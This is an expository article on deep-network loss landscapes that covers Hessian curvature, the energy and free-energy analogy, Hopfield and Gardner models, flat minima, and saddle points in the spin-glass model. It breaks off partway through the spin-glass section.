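# Loss landscapes of deep networks: energy, curvature and flat minima

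## The loss, its Hessian and the idea of energy

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training is the search for values of those numbers that make its outputs match a set of examples. The mismatch, plotted against the adjustable numbers, forms a surface called the loss landscape. Physicists have compared such surfaces with the energy of physical systems since the 1980s. Since the 1990s, some machine-learning researchers have suspected that a network does better on new examples when training ends in a wide, flat valley rather than a narrow one.

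The shape of the loss surface matters for both trainability and generalisation. Trainability is how readily training reduces the loss, and with how large a step. Generalisation is performance on examples not used in training. A landscape could help one and hinder the other, so it is useful to distinguish them.

### Training as descent

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers. In a simple network for recognising images, the first layer multiplies the pixel values by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's results, and so on up to the last layer, whose outputs are scores for the possible answers. The number of weights, P, is a few thousand in some laboratory experiments and billions in a language model. Together, the weights form a vector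 w, which is a point in P-dimensional space.

The loss is the average error over N training examples:

L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(w, xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(w, xᵢ) is the network's output for input xᵢ, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ scores the error on one example. Two common choices of ℓ are squared loss, which is half the square of the difference between output and answer, and cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Cross-entropy is the usual choice for classification and language models.

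Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeated small moves. The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss along each weight, and each move goes against it:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The number η is the learning rate. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through every training example, so practitioners nearly always use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random subset called a mini-batch. With 50,000 training images and mini-batches of 128, each step takes about 1/390 of the full computation. The estimate is correct on average, but each one has some error, so the path jitters. Gradient descent with the exact gradient and infinitely small steps follows a smooth curve called the gradient flow.

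Theorists of training have an advantage over most scientists because the equations of motion are known and an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value along the way, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They attribute the difficulty to complexity, since the equations are nonlinear and couple an enormous number of variables.

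### Curvature and critical points

The gradient describes the slope at a point. To know how the slope changes nearby, one needs second derivatives, and the P-by-P matrix that holds all of them is the Hessian, H. For a small displacement Δ,

L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇L·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Because H is symmetric, it has P perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λ that gives the curvature in that direction. Moving a distance t along an eigenvector changes the loss by ½λt², plus the change due to the slope. The set of eigenvalues is the spectrum, and the largest eigenvalue is the sharpness. A direction is flat if its eigenvalue is at or near zero. In a trained network, most eigenvalues lie in a bulk near zero, with a few large outliers.

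A critical point is where the gradient is zero. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) gives the textbook classification, in which a critical point is a local minimum if all eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive, and a saddle of index r if r of them are negative and the rest positive. For example, the surface ½(a² − b²) has a saddle of index 1 at the origin, because it curves upward along a and downward along b. The classification assumes that no eigenvalue is exactly zero. If one is, the Hessian may not determine the type of critical point. For example, a⁴ and −a⁴ both have zero curvature at the origin, but only a⁴ has a minimum there. Neural network Hessians normally have zero eigenvalues because of how they are structured.

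### The two parts of the Hessian

The loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, so the chain rule applies. For one example and a network with a single output f, the gradient of the error is ℓ′(f)∇f. Differentiating once more gives two terms, one from each factor, and averaging over the examples gives

H = G + S

G = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ″ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ

S = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ ∇²fᵢ

The Gauss–Newton part, G, contains only first derivatives of the network. The residual part, S, contains its second derivatives, and each example's term is multiplied by ℓ′, which for squared loss is the error f − y. If the network fits every example exactly, these factors are all zero, so S is zero no matter how curved f is.

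A network with two weights illustrates this. Let its output be the product uv, with one training example whose correct answer is 1, so the loss is ½(uv − 1)². The Hessian is G + S, where G has v² and u² on its diagonal and uv off it, and S has zeros on its diagonal and uv − 1 off it. At the origin, G is zero and S has eigenvalues +1 and −1, so the origin is a saddle of index 1. At u = v = 1, the network fits its example, S is zero, and G has eigenvalues 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve uv = 1, where the loss stays at zero. If the output is instead the product of three weights, the whole Hessian is zero at the origin, even though the origin is not a minimum.

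If ℓ is convex, as squared loss and cross-entropy are, ℓ″ is never negative, so G has no negative eigenvalues in a network of any size. All negative curvature then comes from S, which is why *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026) calls S the "non-convex contribution". A saddle can therefore have negative eigenvalues only if the network has not yet fitted some training examples.

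The other consequence is that N examples give G at most N curved directions and leave it flat in the rest, because each example adds a matrix with curvature in only one direction. *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020) notes this limit for squared loss. If a network with a million weights and one output fits 50,000 examples exactly, at least 950,000 of its Hessian eigenvalues are zero. With K outputs, the limit rises to N times K.

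It is less clear how far this carries over to an imperfect fit. At a minimum the average gradient is zero, but the errors on single examples need not be. Sagun and colleagues drop S near a minimum only by assuming that the errors are uncorrelated with the network's second derivatives. *The Asymptotic Spectrum of the Hessian of DNN Throughout Training* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2019) treats S as a perturbation that vanishes as the network approaches a global minimum.

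Under cross-entropy, no finite output gives the correct answer a probability of exactly 1. If there are two classes and the network gives the correct one probability p, then ℓ′ has size 1 − p and ℓ″ equals p(1 − p). At p = 0.99 these are 0.01 and 0.0099, so the factor ℓ″ in G is about as small as the factor ℓ′ in S. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) uses this to prove that the largest Hessian eigenvalue goes to zero as the network approaches a perfect fit. A flat region under cross-entropy may therefore reflect only confident predictions.

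The Hessian of a network with a million weights has 10¹² entries, so numerical methods avoid writing it out. They need only its product with a given vector, which takes about as much computation as a few gradients. The product with G requires one forward and one backward pass through the network's derivatives. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses this product to find flat directions around a trained network. It treats the trained network's own outputs as the targets, so the residual is zero at the trained weights and G equals H there.

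### A quadratic with two weights

Curvature decides how fast gradient descent can go, and a quadratic loss shows this exactly. Take two weights a and b, with curvatures 100 and 1:

L = ½(100a² + b²)

The gradient is (100a, b), so one step multiplies a by 1 − 100η and b by 1 − η. After k steps the factors are (1 − 100η)ᵏ and (1 − η)ᵏ. The two weights evolve independently, as do the coordinates of any quadratic when the axes are the eigenvectors of its Hessian.

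A weight shrinks towards zero only if its factor lies between −1 and 1. For a, this requires η to be below 2/100 = 0.02. At η = 0.021 the factor is −1.1, so a flips sign at each step and grows by a factor of nearly 14,000 in a hundred steps. The gentle curvature of b does not prevent this. In general, the learning rate must stay below 2 divided by the sharpness, so a given learning rate η is stable only where the sharpness is below 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same limit with curvatures 20 and 1, where a rate of 0.09 converges and 0.11 diverges. Its experiments show real networks training right at this limit.

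With η = 0.01, well below the limit, the factor for a is exactly zero, so a reaches zero in one step. The factor for b is 0.99, so b needs about 460 steps to shrink 100-fold. If both weights start at 1, the loss falls from 50.5 to 0.49 in the first step, then falls slowly. Much of the slowness of training arises this way, because the steep direction limits the learning rate and a small learning rate makes progress slow along the flat direction.

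A better choice of η helps only a little. Goh (2017), in *Why Momentum Really Works*, derives the best constant rate as 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest curvatures, here 2/101. Both weights then shrink by about 2 per cent a step, and the 100-fold reduction takes 231 steps. The speed depends on the ratio of the two curvatures, called the condition number, which is 100 here. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, is much faster, and its best setting lowers the long-run factor per step from 0.98 to about 0.82.

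Lower sharpness allows a larger learning rate, but directions much flatter than the steepest one slow convergence. On a quadratic, directions of exactly zero curvature do no harm, since moving along them does not reduce the loss.

### Energy, entropy and free energy

Physicists also care about the width of a valley, because of heat. A marble in a bowl settles at the bottom, the point of lowest energy, but a molecule in warm water never settles because its surroundings keep jostling it. We can only ask how often it visits each state.

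Tong's Cambridge lectures, *The Fundamentals of Statistical Mechanics*, derive the Boltzmann distribution from a single postulate: in an isolated system at equilibrium, every accessible state is equally likely. The entropy is the logarithm of the number of accessible states, in units where Boltzmann's constant is one, and the temperature T is defined so that entropy rises with energy at the rate 1/T. Suppose a small system is in contact with a large reservoir at temperature T. When the small system is in a state of energy E, the reservoir has that much less energy, so its entropy is lower by E/T and its number of accessible states is multiplied by exp(−E/T). Each state of the small system therefore has a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), which is the Boltzmann distribution. As T goes to zero, the distribution puts all the probability on the state of lowest energy.

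Probability per state is only half of the matter, because there may be many more states at high energy than at low. Imagine one state of energy 0 and a hundred states of energy 1. At T = 0.1 the single state is favoured by about 220 to 1. At T = 0.5 the hundred states together win by about 13.5 to 1, although each of them is individually less likely. The free energy expresses this trade-off in one quantity:

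F = average energy − T × entropy

For a system that visits states with probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p log p. *The main formulae in statistical thermal physics* (Steane, 2026) shows that, of all probability distributions over the states, the Boltzmann distribution has the lowest free energy. A system at fixed temperature minimises free energy, which is the same as minimising energy only at zero temperature.

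In a smooth valley, the Boltzmann distribution along a direction with curvature λ is a bell curve of width √(T/λ). The valley's share of the probability is therefore proportional to exp(−E₀/T), where E₀ is the energy at its bottom, times 1/√λ for each direction. Equivalently, its free energy is E₀ + (T/2) Σ ln λ, plus terms that are the same for every valley. For example, a valley with curvatures 100 and 1 has a tenth of the volume of one with curvatures 1 and 1, so the wider valley can lie 2.3T higher and still have an equal share. The formula requires every curvature to be positive, so it doesn't apply directly to networks whose Hessians have hundreds of thousands of zero eigenvalues.

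### Loss as energy

The loss corresponds to the energy of a physical system, and the weights correspond to its coordinates, such as the positions of its particles. The negative gradient of the loss is the force. By Newton's law a force produces acceleration, so a marble rolling into a valley would overshoot the bottom and roll back. In a very thick fluid, friction makes inertia negligible, and the velocity is proportional to the force. This motion is gradient flow. Momentum restores some of the inertia, and when the momentum fraction is zero the method reduces to plain gradient descent.

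Heat is modeled as random kicks added to the frictional motion, which physicists call Langevin dynamics. When the kicks have the same strength everywhere and in every direction, the system ends up in the Boltzmann distribution. *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks* (2024) applies these dynamics directly to the weights. It uses the loss times the size of the data set as the energy, because energy grows with the size of a system and the loss is an average. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025), by Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues, starts from ordinary SGD, treats the average training loss as the energy and gets the entropy from the spread of the weights. Gradient flow is then the zero-temperature case.

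The analogy between loss and energy is imperfect, and later disputes depend on where it fails. One difference is that the loss landscape depends on the data, so replacing the training examples moves the valleys, whereas the energy of a gas follows from fixed laws of interaction. For this reason, Huang and Deng (2026) caution in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that the loss is not strictly a physical energy, although they pair loss with energy and SGD noise with temperature.

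Training noise also differs from thermal noise. It comes from disagreement between the gradients of different examples, so it is stronger in some directions than in others and varies across the landscape. Huang and Deng warn that, as a result, SGD often fails to reach a Boltzmann distribution. Where the network fits every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero and the noise vanishes, whereas thermal noise in warm water never stops. The finite step size adds a separate disturbance, even without mini-batches.

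Finding the state of lowest energy is enough to predict what a cold system will do, whereas a low training loss is only a stand-in for low loss on new data. For weights fixed in advance, the two losses converge as the number of examples grows. Sagun and colleagues stress that they may behave very differently when there are at least as many weights as examples, as is usual in deep learning. Such a network can have a whole surface of weight settings with zero training loss. These settings all have the same energy but may give different predictions on new data.

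## 1982–1997: energy functions for neural networks and the first case for flat minima

The physicist John Hopfield introduced the first energy function that physicists made famous for neural networks in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). It describes how the neurons' states change while the weights stay fixed, so it had little to do with training. Later in the decade, other physicists let the weights vary, as they do in a loss landscape.

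### Memories as valleys

Hopfield wanted a memory that could recover a whole item from a fragment, as when an author's name and a year bring back a full reference. The network has n neurons, each either off (Vᵢ = 0) or on (Vᵢ = 1), and a connection of strength Tᵢⱼ joins neurons i and j. At random moments a neuron adds up the strengths of its connections to the neurons that are on. It switches on if the total is positive and off if the total is negative. The energy is

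E = −½ Σ Tᵢⱼ VᵢVⱼ

with the sum over all pairs i ≠ j. When neuron i changes by ΔVᵢ and the others stay as they are, the energy changes by

ΔE = −ΔVᵢ Σⱼ TᵢⱼVⱼ

provided that each connection has the same strength in both directions. If the sum is positive, the neuron can only switch on or stay on, so the energy falls or stays the same. If the sum is negative, the neuron can only switch off or stay off, and the same holds. The number of possible states is finite, so the network eventually stops at a local minimum.

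To put energy minima at chosen patterns, Hopfield raised Tᵢⱼ by 1 for every stored pattern in which neurons i and j agree and lowered it by 1 for every pattern in which they differ. When a network of n neurons is in a stored pattern, that pattern contributes an input of about n/2 to each neuron in the correct direction, while the other patterns add random noise. With 100 neurons and 10 patterns, the correct input is 50 and the noise is typically 21, so each neuron has a probability of about 0.009 of being wrong. In simulations with 100 neurons, five patterns were almost always stable. With fifteen, about half settled within five errors of where they started and the rest drifted far away. Hopfield put the storage limit at about 0.15n patterns.

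The same formula describes a spin glass, a magnet whose atoms pull on one another in randomly conflicting ways, so that its energy has many local minima. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, used spin-glass methods to solve Hopfield's network in the limit of infinitely many neurons. With up to 0.138n stored patterns, each pattern has a minimum very close to it, with at most about 1.5 per cent of the neurons wrong. Above 0.138n, these minima vanish abruptly. They are the lowest minima only below 0.051n. Between the two limits, the lowest minima resemble no stored pattern, but the network can still recall patterns from the higher minima because energy barriers that grow in proportion to n keep it from leaving them.

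When the network stores few patterns for its size, it also has unwanted minima that blend several of them. Raising the temperature, which makes units flip at random, removes these minima before it removes the memories, but it also lowers the storage limit. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) presents this as a case where noise helps.

In these energy functions, the weights fix the shape of the landscape and the neurons' states give the position in it, whereas in a loss landscape the training examples fix the shape and the weights give the position. Results about energy landscapes of this kind therefore do not carry over to loss landscapes, or the reverse. Spin-glass models of the training loss itself came only later, in work such as *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2015).

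### The weights become the variables

Hopfield's rule is only one way to choose weights. In papers of 1987 and 1988, the British physicist Elizabeth Gardner asked how many patterns the best possible weights could store. She considered a single neuron with P incoming weights and N random input patterns, each with a required output of +1 or −1. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no output, so Gardner fixed the length of the weight vector, which confines it to a sphere. Each pattern rules out half of the sphere, and Gardner calculated what fraction remains after all N.

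If the required outputs are coin flips, the surviving fraction is 2⁻ᴺ on average, whatever the inputs. A few sets of outputs with unusually large regions dominate this average, so the typical fraction is smaller. In a large network, the typical fraction reaches zero at N = 2P, or two patterns per weight, which is about 14 times what Hopfield's rule achieves. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, rederived the result by adding one pattern, then one weight, and requiring the answers to be consistent.

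The surviving region is convex, so it has no separate valleys. As N approaches 2P, the region shrinks and any two solutions in it become nearly identical. The problem is much harder when weights are restricted to +1 or −1, and in 1989 Mézard described its capacity as still unknown.

*On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) points out that Gardner's fraction resembles a Boltzmann sum in which every setting of the weights counts either fully or not at all. Gardner and Bernard Derrida then replaced this all-or-nothing rule with an energy, the number of patterns that the neuron gets wrong or gets right by less than a chosen margin. The entropy is the logarithm of the number of weight settings that make a given number of these errors.

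Storing random patterns leaves nothing to generalise, so the next step was to learn a rule from examples. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, assumed that training is noisy and ends in a Boltzmann distribution over networks:

probability of w ∝ exp(−N L(w)/T)

The energy is the total training error, and T measures the noise.

A short calculation gives the theory's main prediction for smooth networks. Suppose the training loss is close to the loss on new data, which is a good approximation at high temperature, and the weights sit in a valley with positive curvatures λ. Along each direction the weights spread with variance T/(Nλ), which adds ½λ × T/(Nλ) = T/(2N) to the loss. Over P directions the excess loss is PT/(2N), so it falls as the inverse of the number of examples. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung found the same law for smooth training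 errors and continuous weights in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*. With discrete weights, the error can instead drop suddenly to zero.

Along a flat direction the weights wander further, but each unit of distance raises the error less, so the curvature cancels. In this approximation, flatness within one valley does not affect the error on new data. It affects only which valley the weights are likely to be in, since a wide valley holds a larger share of the probability. If the network cannot represent the rule exactly, the landscape can also have a spin-glass phase, with many low valleys separated by high barriers.

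All of this assumes that training ends in a Boltzmann distribution. Leen and Moody (1992), in *Weight Space Probability Densities in Stochastic Learning*, showed that stochastic learning in general does not. Its equilibrium depends on an effective potential that reflects both the loss and the noise.

### Two early results on the shape of the loss

In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (1989), Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik worked out all the critical points of the squared loss for a linear network with one hidden layer. The network multiplies its input by two weight matrices, so the loss is not convex in the weights. They proved that, for generic data, every local minimum is a global minimum and every other critical point is a saddle.

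Suppose that such a network has a single hidden unit and must reproduce its own three-dimensional inputs, whose variances along three perpendicular directions are 3, 2 and 1. The hidden unit can carry only one direction. Carrying the first leaves a squared error of 3, the second leaves 4, the third leaves 5, and carrying nothing leaves 6. All four cases are critical points, but only the first is a minimum. When the hidden unit carries the second or third direction, the network can lower its error by turning the unit slightly towards a direction with more variance. When it carries nothing, the network can lower its error by starting to carry a direction.

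The two-weight loss ½(uv − 1)² is the smallest example of the theorem. Huang and Deng caution that deeper linear networks can have saddles with no negative eigenvalue, such as the one at the origin when the network is a product of three weights. The theorem also does not cover the nonlinear networks that people trained in practice, which in those years were small and often failed to converge. Choromanska and colleagues give this unreliability as one reason the field turned to methods with convex losses.

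Yann LeCun, Ido Kanter and Sara Solla studied learning speed in *Eigenvalues of Covariance Matrices* (1991), where they calculated the Hessian spectrum of a single linear neuron. Because the output is linear in the weights, the residual part of the Hessian is zero, and the Hessian is the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs x. The inputs alone therefore determine how fast the neuron can learn.

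With 100 independent inputs that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, the Hessian has one eigenvalue of 25.25 and 99 eigenvalues of 0.25. The large eigenvalue comes from the inputs' shared average of ½. The condition number is 101, so gradient descent is about as slow as on the quadratic with curvatures 100 and 1. Subtracting ½ from every input loses no information and makes every eigenvalue 0.25, so one step of the right size reaches the minimum.

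These figures assume unlimited data. With finite data, chance correlations between the inputs spread out the curvatures. At four random examples per weight, they range from 0.25 to 2.25 times the input variance, so the largest is 9 times the smallest. LeCun, Patrice Simard and Barak Pearlmutter followed up in 1992 with a way to estimate the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a multilayer network during training and set the learning rate from it. Both papers relate curvature to how easily a network trains, but neither settles whether the flatter of two solutions predicts better.

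### Flat minima and description length

Gardner's calculation measured the volume of all the weights that solve a task. In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) proposed maximising a local version of that volume during training. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights where the training error is small and the network computes almost the same function throughout. They argued for this approach using minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down.

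Imagine a sender who must transmit a trained network to a receiver who knows the training inputs but not the answers. For each weight, the sender starts with the range in which the weight could lie, cuts it in half and sends one bit to say which half contains the weight. The sender repeats this until the remaining interval lies inside the tolerated one. The cost is roughly

bits ≈ log₂(range / width of the tolerated interval)

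If a weight lies between −1 and 1 and tolerates an error of ±0.1, the range is 10 times as wide as the tolerated interval, and specifying the weight takes about 3 bits. If it tolerates only ±0.001, the ratio is 1,000 and specifying it takes about 10 bits. (Halving the range until the remaining piece fits inside the interval takes one or two more bits.) For a thousand weights, the difference is more than 6,000 bits.

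A network with a short description should predict better because few networks have one, so a good fit is unlikely to be luck. Thirty bits can specify at most 2³⁰ networks. If the answers to 100 yes-or-no training examples were coin flips, the chance that any of those networks fits all 100 would be at most 2⁻⁷⁰. If one of them does fit, its fit almost certainly reflects a real regularity. The bound holds only if somebody fixed the list of networks before seeing the answers.

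To turn this into an algorithm, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber drew a box around the current weights, with edges parallel to the weight axes, inside which the outputs barely change. They chose its proportions so that every weight, moved to the edge of its interval, disturbs the output equally. For a network with a single output f, the half-width for weight wᵢ is then proportional to 1/|∂f/∂wᵢ|. The number of bits is, up to a constant,

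B = Σᵢ log |∂f/∂wᵢ|

which the algorithm adds up over the training inputs. Gradient descent then minimises the training error plus a multiple of B. The gradient of B involves second derivatives of the network, but products with the Hessian keep the cost of a step within a constant factor of ordinary training.

For squared loss, (∂f/∂wᵢ)² is one example's contribution to the diagonal of the Gauss–Newton part, so B is half the sum of the logarithms of those diagonal entries. This penalty, derived from description length, is nearly the same as the term (T/2) Σ ln λ in the free energy of a valley, which has eigenvalues in place of diagonal entries.

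A weight with no effect on the output makes the logarithm minus infinity, so the program sets a minimum of 10⁻²⁰ for the derivatives. Useless weights are still rewarded so strongly that in practice the algorithm prunes the network. In the first test, networks with 20 hidden units learned from 200 noisy points, on a task where the lowest possible error rate is 9.27 per cent. Ten networks trained the ordinary way averaged 1.2 percentage points above that rate on 120,000 test points. Ten networks trained with flat minimum search, starting from the same weights, averaged less than 0.1 percentage points above it and ended with a single working hidden unit.

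In the other main tests, networks predicted whether the German stock index DAX would rise or fall. A network's score was the total size of the changes whose direction it predicted correctly, minus the total size of the others, as a percentage of all movement. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber compared flat minimum search with ordinary training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and optimal brain surgeon, which uses the Hessian to choose which weights to delete.

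| Prediction | Training / test examples | Ordinary training | Optimal brain surgeon | Weight decay | Flat minimum search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 24 / 68 | 37.8 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 43.6 |
| Monthly | 228 / 100 | 41.6 | 40.4 | 40.8 | 44.4 |
| Weekly | 320 / 100 | 8.1 | 10.7 | 13.0 | 21.3 |

Flat minimum search has a large lead on the weekly data, but its quarterly lead over weight decay is only 0.1 points across seven runs, which is negligible. Weight decay had the lower mean squared error on the test data in all three tests. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber rejected that measure because their method makes few mistakes but large ones, and a trader cares about direction. Their objection is fair, but the case for their method then depends on one score, one stock index and networks with eight or nine hidden units.

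The experiments also compare training methods, and pruning alone could explain much of the gain. None of them tests whether flatter networks predict better among those trained ordinarily. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber considered picking the flattest of several ordinary runs but rejected the idea because, they wrote, ordinary training "runs away from flat ranges in weight space".

The argument needs a prior, an assumption about which networks are likely before seeing the data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber counted it as an advantage that they needed no special prior over weights, only one over the functions that a network can compute. But their prior for a function is the probability of getting it by drawing weights at random. This gives higher probability to functions that fill a large region of weight space, which amounts to assuming that flatness is good. They acknowledged that the method suffers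 if this prior does not match the real world, or if the noise in the data has a non-zero mean or is more often large than small.

The prior enters the bit count as the range of values allowed for each weight. A range of 60 instead of 2 adds about 5 bits to every weight, but these extra bits cancel when comparing two minima of the same network. The effect of a bell-shaped prior does not cancel, because a weight far from zero takes more bits to describe than one near zero with the same tolerance. The widest valley may then no longer have the shortest description.

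The box volume measured for a given network also depends on the choice of axes. If a network outputs uv and its weights are u = v = 1, the weights can move far along the curve uv = 1 without changing the function, but a box with edges along u and v must stay small. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber noted that their boxes may underestimate flat regions for this reason. From 2017, critics made the stronger argument that rescaling the weights can change the measured flatness without changing any prediction.

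## 2014–2015: saddle points and the spin-glass model of the loss

Gradient descent stops wherever the gradient is zero, and for decades researchers worried that it would stop in a minimum with a much higher loss than the best possible one. In 1992, Blum and Rivest proved that training even a very simple network is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, says that such concerns were a major reason the field shrank. But people who trained larger networks with SGD kept getting nearly the same performance from every run. In 2014 and 2015, several researchers proposed an explanation from the physics of disordered materials, that poor minima are rare and saddles are common in high dimensions.

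### Saddles in a random landscape

A random function of one variable has many minima and maxima but no saddles. With P variables, a critical point is a minimum only if the curvature is positive along all P eigenvectors of the Hessian. If each sign were an independent coin flip, a critical point in 100 variables would be a minimum with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.

The eigenvalues of a random matrix are not independent, however. In a large symmetric matrix with random Gaussian entries, they follow a semicircular distribution centred on zero and repel one another, so two are rarely close together. For all of them to be positive, they must fit into half their usual range. Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, calculated that the probability of this falls as exp(−(ln 3/4)P²) for a P × P matrix. For P = 100 that is about 10⁻¹¹⁹³.

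*The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces* (Bray and Dean, 2006) showed why this tiny number does not apply to critical points. It studied Gaussian random fields, which are random functions whose values at any set of points have a joint bell-shaped distribution. Height and curvature are correlated in such a field. A very low place probably has higher ground all around it, so the curvature there tends to be positive in every direction. The Hessian's eigenvalues still form a semicircle, but its centre moves to the right as the energy falls. Shifting the whole semicircle is much more likely than squeezing it. Bray and Dean's formulas imply that minima are rarer than critical points as a whole by a factor of about e^P, which is 10⁴³ for P = 100.

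Half of the eigenvalues are negative when the semicircle is centred at zero. This fraction falls to about 20 per cent if the centre moves right by half the semicircle's radius, and to zero if it moves by the full radius. Critical points at high energy are therefore almost all saddles with many downhill directions, and below a certain energy almost all critical points are minima.

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues concluded from this in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) that nearly every local minimum is almost as good as the global one. That is stronger than what Bray and Dean showed. In their model, most minima have one typical energy whatever the size of the region, while the global minimum gets lower as the region grows because there are more places where a low minimum can occur. The safer conclusion is that high-energy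 minima are exponentially rare.

### Looking for saddles in small networks

A neural network's loss is not a random field, so Dauphin and colleagues looked for the same relation in real networks. They trained small networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, both shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. To find critical points they used Newton's method, which is a bad way to train a network but suited to this search because it can converge to saddles. The method divides the gradient's component along each Hessian eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue. On the surface ½(a² − b²), it jumps to the saddle at the origin in a single step, because dividing by the negative curvature along b reverses the direction of movement.

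On the digits, they ran 200 searches. Half started from slightly perturbed weights taken at random moments in 20 training runs, and half from random weights. On the photographs, they trained 100 networks for 10 to 300 passes through the data and searched from each network's final weights. In both cases, the critical points lay along a curve on which the fraction of negative eigenvalues rose with the loss. The whole spectrum also shifted toward lower values as the loss increased.

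However, the spectrum had a large peak at zero, which a Gaussian field does not predict, so it was not a semicircle. The sample was also biased, because Bray and Dean's calculation counts every critical point equally, while most of these searches started on or near the training path. Bray and Dean had raised the same concern about computer studies of glasses, which start their searches from a system in equilibrium.

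If saddles are common, the practical problem is how long gradient descent takes to leave them. Along a direction with curvature −0.01, a learning rate of 0.01 multiplies the distance from the saddle by 1.0001 at each step, so moving 100 times further away takes about 46,000 steps. The loss barely changes for much of that time, so the saddle looks like a local minimum. Dauphin and colleagues proposed the saddle-free Newton method, which divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector of the Hessian by the absolute value of the eigenvalue. The distance then doubles at every step, so moving 100 times further away takes only seven steps.

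They applied an approximate version of the saddle-free method to an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it) with seven hidden layers. SGD stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0 on MNIST. Continuing from that point with the saddle-free method reduced the error to 0.57, against a previous best of 0.69. The method also improved a recurrent network for character-by-character text prediction after SGD had stalled, and the network's final Hessian had fewer negative eigenvalues.

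These gains do not prove that saddles caused the stalls, because dividing by the size of the curvature also speeds up progress in a long, narrow valley with no saddle, like the quadratic with curvatures 100 and 1. The recurrent network gives somewhat better evidence, because a damped Newton method, which is designed for valleys, did little to help it.

### From a sum over paths to a spin glass

Dauphin and colleagues had shown a resemblance between networks and random fields but gave no reason for it. Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive one. They took a network with H layers of weights, one output and rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. On a given example, each unit either passes its input on unchanged or blocks it, so the output is a sum over all paths from an input to the output:

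Y = q Σ (input at the start of the path) × (1 if the path is active, otherwise 0) × (product of the H weights on the path)

Here q is a constant that sets the scale. A path is active if none of its units blocks the signal. For example, a network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has H = 3, a million paths and 20,100 weights. The sum is exact, but the paths share inputs and weights, which makes it hard to analyse. Choromanska and colleagues therefore simplified it with a series of assumptions:

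- **Independent inputs.** Every path gets its own random Gaussian input. In the example network, each real input feeds 10,000 paths.
- **Independent path activity.** Each path is active with the same probability, whatever the inputs are. Averaging over this activity replaces the ones and zeros with a constant.
- **Redundancy.** A network with few distinct weight values predicts almost as well as the original. Choromanska and colleagues cite work in which up to 95 per cent of the weights were redundant. In their own check on MNIST, they allowed only three values for each weight and lost less than 2.5 per cent in accuracy.
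- **Uniformity.** The distinct weights are spread so evenly over the connections that every ordered combination of H of them occurs on about the same number of paths. The number of distinct weights, Λ, is set to the H-th root of the number of paths. In the example Λ is 100, and each of the 100³ combinations occurs exactly once.
- **Spherical weights.** The squares of the distinct weights add up to a fixed total, so the weight vector lies on a sphere. Weight decay has a similar effect, though it only discourages large weights.

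The loss needs one more step. Choromanska and colleagues used the absolute error and the hinge loss, which is zero for confident correct answers and otherwise grows linearly. For the hinge loss, they replaced the choice between the zero part and the linear part with a coin flip independent of the output. The loss is then linear in the output. The correct answer, +1 or −1, now only multiplies a symmetric random quantity, which does not change its distribution, so the answer drops out. What remains, apart from constants, is

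L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X(i₁, …, i_H) w(i₁) ⋯ w(i_H)

where the sum runs over all combinations of H weights and each X is an independent Gaussian number. This is the energy of the H-spin spherical spin glass. The weights act as the spins of a magnet, every group of H spins interacts with a random strength, and the training data supply those strengths.

### The band below the threshold

The mathematicians Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý had already counted the critical points of this function for large Λ. Their results depend on a threshold,

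E_inf = 2√((H − 1)/H)

which is about 1.633 for H = 3. Above an energy of −1.633Λ, critical points are almost certainly saddles whose index grows with Λ. The lowest possible energy is about −1.657Λ, as Sagun, Güney and colleagues (2014), in *Explorations on High Dimensional Landscapes*, calculated. Minima and saddles of low index therefore lie in a band whose top is only 1.5 per cent above the bottom.

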